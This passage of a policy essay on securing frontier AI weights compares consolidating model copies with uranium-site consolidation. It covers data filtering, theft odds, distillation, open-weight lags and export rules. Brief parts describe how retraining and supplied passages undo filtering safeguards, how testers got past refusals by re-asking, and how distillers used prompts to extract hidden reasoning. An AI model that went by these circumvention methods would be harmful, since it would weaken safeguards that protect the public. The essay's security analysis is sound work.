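| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8 to 9 percent of documents | No loss seen | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, held in reserved parameters | Other learning 6 percent slower | 92 million tokens to recover |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
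| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 20 percent of text, plus suppression | Very small in general text, larger in biology | 2.09 million tokens to recover |

Filtering reduces general ability only slightly in these experiments, and the losses are mostly in neighbouring subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters did not harm their performance on other proteins. However, a vaccine researcher may need the model only for its ability in the neighbouring subjects.

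The results on retraining are much less consistent. Filtering alone withstood retraining on 85 million tokens or more in the Wikipedia experiment, but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. Adding suppression raised the latter figure about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, still only about 0.01 percent of the original training tokens. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi counted the knowledge as restored once the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and they retrained it on papers from the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, and a model may pick up the style of a subject before it learns the facts.

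### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that would cost about $136, a trivial amount for anyone able to steal frontier weights.

They think collecting the right text would be a bigger obstacle. The papers and test questions they used, which are fairly harmless, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material would be harder to find. This would hinder a small group much more than a state, so filtering, like conversion to HALEU, is least effective against states. It is still valuable because people who lack expertise have the most to gain from a stolen model.

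A thief might not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully, and a search tool could supply such passages automatically. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, and it largely stopped the models from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring if a frontier model can combine many papers into a plan.

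Developers could filter hazardous material out of a model's training data and keep it in a separate library that only trusted users can connect to the model. Vaccine researchers with access would regain much of what filtering had removed, and a thief who took only the weights would not get the library.

Nobody has publicly tested any of this at the scale of a frontier model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 2-terabyte model has a trillion parameters, about 145 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It is also unclear how model size affects recovery. Recovery was harder in larger protein models, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

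Most frontier developers filter their training data to some extent, according to Rathi and Radford. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content. Removing these does little to make stolen weights less dangerous. The report leaves filtering aimed at specific harms to future training.

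### When general ability is the danger

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Hacking is different, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing it. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but removing the underlying skill would mean removing much of the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

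The same difficulty affects safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo interprets Anthropic's own results as showing that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5.1 points on a coding test unrelated to hacking. Anthropic lets all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps people who repair software but could also help attackers.

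Programming ability has no known equivalent of the 20 percent line for uranium. Losing a filtered model might pose much less biological risk but just as much cybersecurity risk. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could cause "serious damage" in cybersecurity without its safeguards.

### Users who need their own copy

Remote access does not help people on isolated networks, including many in national security. Other users could connect but do not want to depend on a remote service. A government might worry about its hospitals or ministries relying on a model that a foreign company, or that company's own government, could cut off using the same control that lets them withdraw a dangerous one. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave such governments a concrete reason for concern.

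These users could run a smaller, filtered model locally and send harder work to a remote service when they have a connection. This would suit a hospital better than a military unit that needs frontier abilities while disconnected. The unit could use hardware-locked weights, but the machine would have to hold its own key. The developer could not then revoke access remotely, and a thief who took the machine would have both the encrypted weights and the key, protected only by the hardware. Shevlane likewise considers restrictions on local copies weaker than those on cloud services, because the local restrictions have to be built into software the user possesses.

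High-performance reactors kept using HEU because no suitable replacement fuel was ready. Users who need a frontier model offline similarly lack a proven substitute for holding the weights. Until locked hardware is proven, they can either accept a weaker model or hold the full weights in a highly secure data centre, which adds another site to guard.

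## Whether fewer copies of weights would cut risk as much as fewer uranium sites

A secure data centre for offline users adds a security domain, while moving other users to remote access can remove one. If the domains fail independently, the formula for uranium sites gives a first estimate of how much each one adds to the risk. Suppose that each has a 2 percent chance of theft a year (all probabilities in these calculations are illustrative). With five domains, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. With two, it is 1 − 0.98^2, or 4.0 percent. Removing three of the five domains therefore cuts the risk by 59 percent, as would clearing three of five equally risky reactors. Halving the number of replicas inside each of the five domains would leave the risk at 9.6 percent.

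Domains are also less independent than reactors. Suppose that the developer sends new weights to every domain through a central system, which has a 3 percent chance of a theft each year. The total annual chance of a theft is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.98^5, or 12.3 percent, with five domains and 6.8 percent with two. Closing three domains therefore removes 44 percent of the risk, instead of 59 percent without the central system.

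### The public record of weight theft

Too few thefts are known to judge whether 2 percent is realistic. Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. The earlier Meta and Mistral leaks came from outsiders who had received the files legitimately, which is a reason to have fewer holders.

In 2026 intruders broke into several companies that run models for others. The case closest to a theft of weights was at Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers. In early October someone got into customer accounts using one set of the company's internal credentials, which exposed many customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of them. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole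 data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) describes a second break-in later that month, when a failure at an outside cloud provider let intruders reach Fireworks' development machines. But neither article mentions the loss of a closed frontier model, and Notion, an affected customer, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports thefts of customers' prompts from three other hosting companies. Smaller hosts like these may be much easier to break into than the large clouds that run closed frontier models, so the incidents are weak evidence of the risk at those clouds. But they suggest that an outside host can be the least secure place where a developer keeps its weights, and the first place worth removing them from.

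No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring. If such models had been in five domains for three years, or 15 domain-years, and the annual risk of theft in each domain were 18 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no thefts. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn that a company was hacked.

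### Other routes to the same capability

Preventing a theft achieves little if the would-be thief can soon get an equally capable model in another way. Let q be the chance of theft in a year and r the chance that the same attacker gains the same capability by another route. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds one way or another is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)

The table applies this to the move from five domains to two.

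| Chance of success by another route (r) | Total with five domains | Total with two domains | Share of the total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 9.6 percent | 4.0 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 percent | 10.5 percent | 4.9 percent | 53 percent |
| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 13.6 percent | 27 percent |
| 50 percent | 54.8 percent | 52.0 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 91.0 percent | 90.4 percent | Less than 1 percent |

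A terrorist group seeking highly enriched uranium belongs near the top of the table. It cannot enrich uranium itself, and anything it bought on the black market would first have to be stolen by someone else. The main alternative to stolen material is a gift from a state, which few governments would risk. Clearing a site therefore keeps almost all of its benefit, because the group is unlikely to get the uranium another way.

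A state seeking a frontier model may belong near the bottom, because it has several alternatives. One is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies used fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid users' identities, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning, and they switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that one of the companies, Moonshot AI, allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an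 attack on China's AI development.

The number of domains that hold the weights makes little difference to distillers, who need only the model's answers. Just Security reports that Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts used by three Chinese companies. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

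How much distillers gain is disputed. Brundage thought in 2025 that people sometimes overstated the gain, since DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models even if DeepSeek had distilled one of them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related argument from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distilled models' abilities may not last as developers get better at blocking distillation. The US agencies considered distillation more important, calling it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Even on their account, distillation is less useful than stealing the weights, because it takes months and usually produces an inferior model.

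A state could also steal training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years' worth of methods could train an equivalent model with one-eighth of the computing. The methods would also help the thief build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model and only some clues about how to build its successor. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human spying highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

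Finally, a state's own companies may catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies' own research, distillation and any undiscovered theft all affect this figure, so it is a rough guide to how long China has had to wait for an equivalent model, but it does not show how long the wait would be if the other routes were closed.

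### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can also download an open-weight model, including groups that could never train or distil one themselves. Three organisations have measured how far these models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI measured both general ability and hacking, and lists its results in *Open-weight models*.

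| Organisation | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
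| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The differences come partly from the choice of tests. AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it tested fewer of them, and it warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. These comparisons also use released models. Developers have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the weights most worth stealing.

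These lags make r depend on how long an attacker will wait. It may be close to 100 percent for someone content to have today's best abilities a year from now, but it is much lower for someone who wants them this month. A thief who took a model on its release day would gain roughly four to eight months over someone waiting for an open-weight equivalent. Preventing the theft would give defenders those months to repair software before attackers have models as capable as the ones that found the flaws. That benefit is still much smaller than the benefit of keeping uranium from a terrorist group that might never find another source.

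Small criminal groups have fewer choices than states until an open-weight equivalent of a frontier model appears. They can hijack a company's account with a model provider, and Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. But the provider's safeguards still apply to a hijacked account, and the provider can close it. Once criminals can download an equivalent model, neither limit applies. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

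Reducing r makes consolidation more worthwhile. If r fell from 50 to 10 percent, the move from five domains to two would lower the total by 5.1 percentage points instead of 2.8. Fewer domains might also reduce r slightly, because distillers send requests through cloud companies and resellers, and a developer with fewer sales channels has fewer places to look for them. The US agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

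### Copying, ageing and the need for chips

Inspectors may notice a theft of uranium because less is left, but copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so the developer has to detect the copying itself, from access logs or unusual outgoing traffic. A thief who copies weights also gets the whole model at once, whereas the engineer at Luch smuggled uranium out over several months.

A bomb uses up its uranium, but a thief can copy stolen weights for any number of other people. Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. One theft could therefore raise r to nearly 100 percent for everyone else, and the developer would gain little by guarding that model in its remaining domains. This makes preventing the first theft more valuable. How far the copies spread would depend on the thief. A state might keep the model secret to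 preserve its advantage, while a criminal group might sell it.

Stolen weights lose much of their value once an equivalent model is free to download, whereas stolen uranium stays usable indefinitely because U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. If an equivalent appears four months after release, most of the extra danger from theft falls within those months. At 2 percent a year for each domain, the chance of a theft in four months is 3.3 percent with five domains and 1.3 percent with two. Consolidation still removes about 60 percent of the risk, but the absolute reduction is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 over a full year.

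A developer could take advantage of this by keeping a new model in two domains for its first few months and adding others later. The uranium programmes had no such option, because waiting never made the material safer. The delay would be expensive, since customers most want a new model in those same months. Its length would also depend on other companies' releases, because the weights would stay worth stealing for longer if those companies withheld open-weight models with a particular dangerous ability. The ability itself stays just as dangerous as the model ages, but attackers no longer need to steal a model to get it.

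A thief also needs chips to run the model, but not many for a single copy. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, running the 18-chip replica from the earlier example continuously would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, and might need to spend much less. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices.

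Chips constrain a state much more if it wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy, which would take thousands of running copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so chips used for a stolen model would have to come from other work. Limits on chip supply therefore reduce the economic and military gain from theft more than they reduce the danger of one serious attack.

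### Whether securing weights is futile

Some critics doubt that protecting weights is worth attempting. The security specialist Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares them to the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded it for about 20 years. By about 1995 Linux, a free alternative, had become good enough to replace Unix for most purposes, and the secret was no longer worth much. Muffett thinks RAND's advice to centralise copies would suit a company's personnel database but is useless for frontier models. He thinks developers should publish their work and compete by innovating faster.

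The history of Unix supports only part of this argument. The code leaked because many universities had copies, which is a reason to have fewer holders. But the code lost its value because programmers wrote a replacement, and better security at AT&T would not have prevented that. Muffett is also mainly concerned with commercial advantage. A company can recover from losing a trade secret by building something better, but that would not protect a hospital from an attack that uses the stolen model.

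Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object to the nuclear comparison more broadly. They argue that nuclear energy has a clear technical boundary between peaceful and military use, while the same AI model can help design a drug or a neurotoxin. AI development is also spread across the private sector. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero expect that nobody will be able to stop advanced models from spreading once they exist, so they would rather control chips and negotiate limits on how states use AI. Their argument fits published models better than closed ones, for which the public record does not yet support such a strong prediction, since no theft of a closed model has been publicly confirmed.

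Brundage accepts that security against states is hard and expensive, and does not expect companies to protect most of their research secrets. But Brundage thinks protecting weights is more realistic, and compares them with the private keys that underpin secure websites. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them. The keys are a useful precedent for combining security with wide use, but they are tiny and their owners can keep them in simple devices that do little else, whereas a frontier model has to run on thousands of complex chips.

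Brundage wants stealing a model to cost more than recreating it. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and Brundage expected frontier training runs to soon cost more. A state might therefore consider a billion-dollar operation against a developer worthwhile. The developer has to pay for its defences while competing with companies only a few months behind. Brundage thinks a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for any one company. Brundage recommends strict protection for selected models, with governments and companies sharing the cost of developing the tools.

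Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also support partial security, finding worthwhile improvements at every level. They say that a company could reasonably protect its weights to a higher standard than its research methods. A defence that stops criminals but not the most capable states is still useful, because criminals have fewer alternatives to theft. Muffett's argument is most convincing for a model that an open-weight release has already matched, and much less so for one that nobody else can yet match.

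### Whether concentration creates a richer target

Consolidation could also make the remaining domains more attractive targets. The move from five domains to two would not reduce the overall risk if it raised the annual risk at each remaining domain from 2 percent to 4.9 percent.

Consolidation need not give a thief more to steal at each site, however. If all five domains held the same model, a thief who broke into either of the remaining two would get no more than from any of the original five. Similarly, adding uranium to an already large store barely raises the risk of theft. A site does become a more valuable target if several developers share it, or if it also holds training methods and customers' data. Keeping different companies' models in separate domains would limit that danger, even within the same building.

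Persistent attackers are a more serious problem for the calculation. In Bunn's uranium model, closing sites does not necessarily reduce the number of attempts. Terrorist groups could make only a few, but a state that wants a particular AI model may keep trying. Suppose it makes five attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The annual risk is 9.6 percent whether the state tries five domains once each or divides the same attempts between two, so closing three equally secure domains would not by itself reduce the risk.

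Consolidation helps against such an attacker only if it lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, for example by removing the weakest domain or freeing money for better defences. If attempts at the weakest domain succeeded 10 percent of the time and the attacker knew it, five attempts would give a 41 percent chance of theft. Clearing that domain would reduce the chance of theft to 9.6 percent if attempts elsewhere succeeded 2 percent of the time.

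A larger site may also employ more people. Two sites with 400 staff each have more potential insiders than five with 100 each, so the developer would have to limit who can access the weights as it closes domains.

### What concentration costs

Fewer domains leave a service more exposed to a single failure. If one of five equal domains stops, the service loses a fifth of its capacity, but if one of two stops, it loses half. Suppose a developer needs 100,800 chips to meet demand, as in the earlier example, and wants to keep serving everyone when any one domain fails. With five domains, the remaining four must carry the full load, so the developer needs 126,000 chips. With two, each must be able to carry the full load alone, which takes 201,600 chips. The extra 75,600 chips would cost far more than most security measures.

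A security domain can include several data centres in different regions, so a fire or power cut at one need not stop the others. But a faulty update or a revoked credential could stop them all at once. A developer might accept occasional interruptions for a research service but not for software that hospitals depend on.

Concentration also gives the organisations that control the remaining domains more power over who can use the model and on what terms. AISI lists dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, because no provider can change or withdraw a copy that users run themselves. Customers of Fable 5 had no such protection from the US export controls. A developer with only two domains would also be in a weak position if one of the cloud companies raised its prices.

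People who defend computer systems may need models they can run themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

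Their dispute is about publishing weights, which is a much larger step than keeping a closed model in a few extra domains. Defenders could use a closed model remotely without adding copies, as long as the provider gave them access and stayed online during an attack. If an attack cut off a hospital's internet connection, the hospital could not reach the model.

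## What could move developers and governments to hold fewer copies

A developer that withdraws its weights from a cloud may lose computing capacity and customers, whereas an owner of idle uranium lost little by giving it up. But the developer also has a reason to hold fewer copies that uranium owners lacked, because its weights are its main product and could be stolen. Governments can influence both the losses and the benefits of holding fewer copies, although no rule in force in December 2026 limits how many a developer may hold.

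### Why developers spread their copies

Leading AI chips are scarce, so a developer that wants more has to rent from whichever companies have some to spare. Each new supplier can add a security domain. Many businesses also prefer to buy AI through the cloud company that already stores their data, but selling through a cloud company doesn't necessarily require giving it a copy of the weights.

Response time is often a weak reason to spread copies across many sites. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 km away takes about 0.1 seconds. Generating a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds, so the distance adds about 1 percent to the wait. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, or when a software agent makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

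Some countries and regulated industries require certain data to stay within national borders. If the rule covers processing as well as storage, the model has to run there too. A developer could use its own staff and controls at the local data centre, which would add a location without adding a wholly separate domain. The local government would still have legal power over the building, though. Governments with isolated networks are a stronger reason to add copies, since a model outside the network can't serve them. Spreading a service over several domains also makes a failure at any one less damaging.

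### What a theft would cost the developer

Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, called weights extremely valuable intellectual property in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish thought this gave companies enough reason to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5, which might cost a third of an AI company's budget. That figure was a guess made before RAND proposed a cheaper option, secure data centres that only run finished models. Still, any company that spent that much on security would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

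Suppose the 100,800 chips in the earlier example are split equally among five domains, each with a 2 percent annual chance of theft. Leaving one domain lowers the annual chance of at least one theft from 9.6 to 7.8 percent. The table shows what leaving would cost the developer each year, and how large its own loss from a theft would have to be for the move to pay for itself. It assumes that a chip costs $4 an hour to rent and earns $2 an hour more than that.

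| What happens to the 20,160 chips | Annual cost of leaving | Loss from a theft that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot replace them | $353 million | $19 billion |
| It rents the same number in a remaining domain for 5 percent more | $35 million | $1.9 billion |

A leading developer might well lose $1.9 billion if someone stole its best model, but a $19 billion loss would mean losing a large part of its business. The most useful offer to a developer is therefore replacement capacity in a domain it already uses, much as reactor operators needed replacement fuel. Cash on the scale of the uranium deals would achieve little, because the $30 million to $40 million that Kazakhstan received would cover about a month of the larger cost.

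Neither loss in the table includes the harm that a stolen model could do to other people. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so it has too little reason to remove copies on its own. This is the main argument for government rules or public funding.

### The American rule on exporting weights

In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule restricting exports of frontier weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, said in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. The rule created an export category, 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). Exporting such weights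 to any country required a licence unless an exception applied, and officials would normally refuse licence applications.

The rule also set conditions for approved operators of data centres abroad. In the text CustomsMobile reproduces, they needed permission to train a controlled model in any country not on an approved list. The rule restricted where they could store or transfer the model's weights, but let them sell access to models through an interface. It therefore favoured remote access over extra copies abroad, although it did not limit copies inside the United States.

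Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. It was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that this announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The framework remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

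Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had weakened the case for remote access through its use of export controls. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as an export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. Anthropic could not identify foreign users quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Washington Examiner reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

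Under the 2025 framework, a foreign customer could use a model freely but would have struggled to get a copy. If sending a model's answers abroad requires the same licence as exporting its weights, a foreign customer gains no legal advantage by using the model remotely instead of holding a copy. The order's legal basis is uncertain. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access.

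The rule that replaced the framework in November 2026 applies to chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that provides computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS counts data centres together if they share work and replicate data as a unified whole. A regulator could use a similar test to count security domains instead of buildings.

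### Security duties in Europe, the states and the companies

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for a register of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights, controls on copying to unmanaged devices, and encryption. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

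A European regulator with access to such a register would have the inventory needed for any limit on copies. But a developer could list 50 locations and still follow the code if it protected them all.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. New York's RAISE Act will require published safety frameworks from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors could check whether a developer knows where its weights are, but they could fault it for holding too many copies only if its own framework set a limit.

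Developers could set such a limit themselves, as RAND recommends from SL3 onwards, but Anthropic has not published one.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on locations or copies |
|---|---|---|
| US control on exporting weights | Never enforced, now rescinded | Would have limited countries and recipients, with no cap on copies |
| US order to Anthropic | Lifted after 18 days | Restricted transfers and remote use alike |
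| US rule on remote access to chips | In force | Restricts the supply of chips, not weights |
| EU code of practice | In force for companies that signed | Asks for a register of locations and for protection |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Asks developers to publish how they protect weights |
| New York and Illinois laws | Start in 2027, with Illinois audits from 2028 | Add published frameworks and audits, with no cap |
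| Anthropic's own measures | Voluntary | Reduce access and stray copies, with no published cap |

### Making each extra site cost more

The American security rules that led nuclear sites to give up uranium made owners pay for security at every site they kept. An equivalent rule for AI would require holders to show, in tests they pay for, that each domain with frontier weights can withstand a defined attacker. Developers and cloud companies would pay, and would pass some of the cost on to customers. None of the measures in the table works this way, although any duty to protect all copies makes an extra location somewhat more expensive.

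On the earlier assumptions, a cost of $50 million a year per domain would not make a developer leave a domain that earned it $353 million. The developer would leave if it could move the work elsewhere for $35 million. A rule that imposed such a cost would therefore work best when chips were plentiful, and during a shortage it might just raise prices.

Bunn warned that nuclear sites sometimes built fences that satisfied the rule but would not stop a thief, and recommended realistic tests in which teams play the attackers. Counting domains would raise the same problem. A developer might declare five data centres to be one domain without removing anyone's access, so inspectors would have to test which copies a single stolen credential could reach.

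*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a regulator that would approve the largest training runs before they began, once the developer had shown that the agreed security measures were in place. A government with this power could also decide where the weights may be stored before the first checkpoint exists, while a complete record of copies is still possible. The proposal would require developers to protect the weights but does not suggest limiting the number of copies, and the United States has not adopted it. It would also require skilled inspectors, and the paper lists companies secretly using unapproved models internally as one of the obstacles.

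### Chips in exchange for security

Congress once made American HEU exports conditional on a promise to convert to low-enriched uranium. Chip exports could give the US similar leverage over data centres abroad, and the 2025 framework came close to using them that way. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved operator would not need a licence for each purchase, and its chips would not count against the host country's quota. In return, it would have to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and data security. An operator that could not vouch for everything itself would have to name the other companies involved, which would have shown officials where responsibility for security was divided.

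To promote consolidation, a government would have to add a condition on weights, for example that an operator could receive frontier weights only if it removed them from another domain. The operator would bear most of the cost, and the government would need only officials to check compliance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not include such a condition in its AI Diffusion Framework, and it removed most of the framework without enforcing its requirements.

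Later attempts suggest that broad conditions on chips are hard to sustain. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Licensing under the draft would have depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

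The November rule is narrower, adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempting companies headquartered in the United States. BIS adopted it to stop chips reaching China, but it may also leave American cloud companies with more of the computing in those countries, and so put weights there under fewer operators.

Export controls also give a government little leverage over chips that never leave the United States. For domestic data centres, a government could instead offer land, power connections or permits sooner to builders whose new site would let a developer close a less secure one. This would provide the replacement capacity that developers need most, and it might cost the government less than a subsidy.

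### Public money and shared facilities

Bunn proposed an international fund that would match what nuclear sites spent on projects that clearly improved their security. For AI, Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially, and the experts they consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. As the paper discloses, some of the people who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from such spending. The economic argument does not depend on who makes it, and the paper was independently reviewed.

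Brundage suggests tax credits for chip companies that speed up confidential computing, and publicly funded software that lets a developer's staff use and fine-tune models without being able to take the weights. Both would make each copy safer. The software could also reduce the number of copies, because researchers would have less reason to keep their own.

A shared facility could reduce the number of domains more directly. Several developers might keep their most sensitive models in one publicly funded data centre of the kind RAND has designed, with each developer's models in a separate compartment. This is still a proposal, and developers would join only if the facility offered capacity they could not get elsewhere. It would reduce the risk only if they then removed the same weights from less secure places.

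Governments could start by requesting fewer copies for their own use. If several American agencies each want a frontier model on an isolated network, they could share one well-protected installation. The agencies can decide this themselves, as the Energy Department did when it moved uranium and plutonium out of its own laboratories. They would have to share the installation's capacity, and some secret work might be too sensitive to run there.

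Governments could also use their purchasing to influence developers' commercial services. Bunn complained that the United States would refuse contracts to a Russian nuclear site for helping Iran, but not for security so poor that Iranian agents could steal its uranium. He wanted good security to become part of the "price of admission" to the nuclear market. Brundage similarly suggests that governments consider confidential computing when they award contracts. Governments could go slightly further and favor developers with few, well-tested domains, but this would matter most to companies that earn much of their revenue from government.

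### Commitments with a number and a date

Nuclear security summits gave leaders a deadline for fulfilling their promises. AI companies have made one comparable promise, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, but set no target for the number of copies.

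A stronger commitment would name a number, such as "no more than three security domains for any new frontier model by the end of 2027". Outsiders could not verify every copy, but an auditor could compare the number with the developer's contracts and its register of locations. Companies would be more willing to promise this together than separately, because if only one company withdrew its model from a cloud provider, it could lose customers to a rival that stayed. But a joint promise might reduce the supply of AI services, so competition authorities would probably want to examine it.

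Companies might share the details more readily with each other than with the public. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear operators realised that a disaster at the worst-run plant could ruin the whole industry, so they formed organisations to inspect one another's safety. These organisations could not fine anyone, but Bunn reports that few operators wanted their peers to see them as laggards. AI developers compete much more closely than nuclear operators do and would be very unlikely to let rivals inspect their systems. An independent body that kept each company's inventory confidential would be more realistic.

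### Customers who see remote access as dependence

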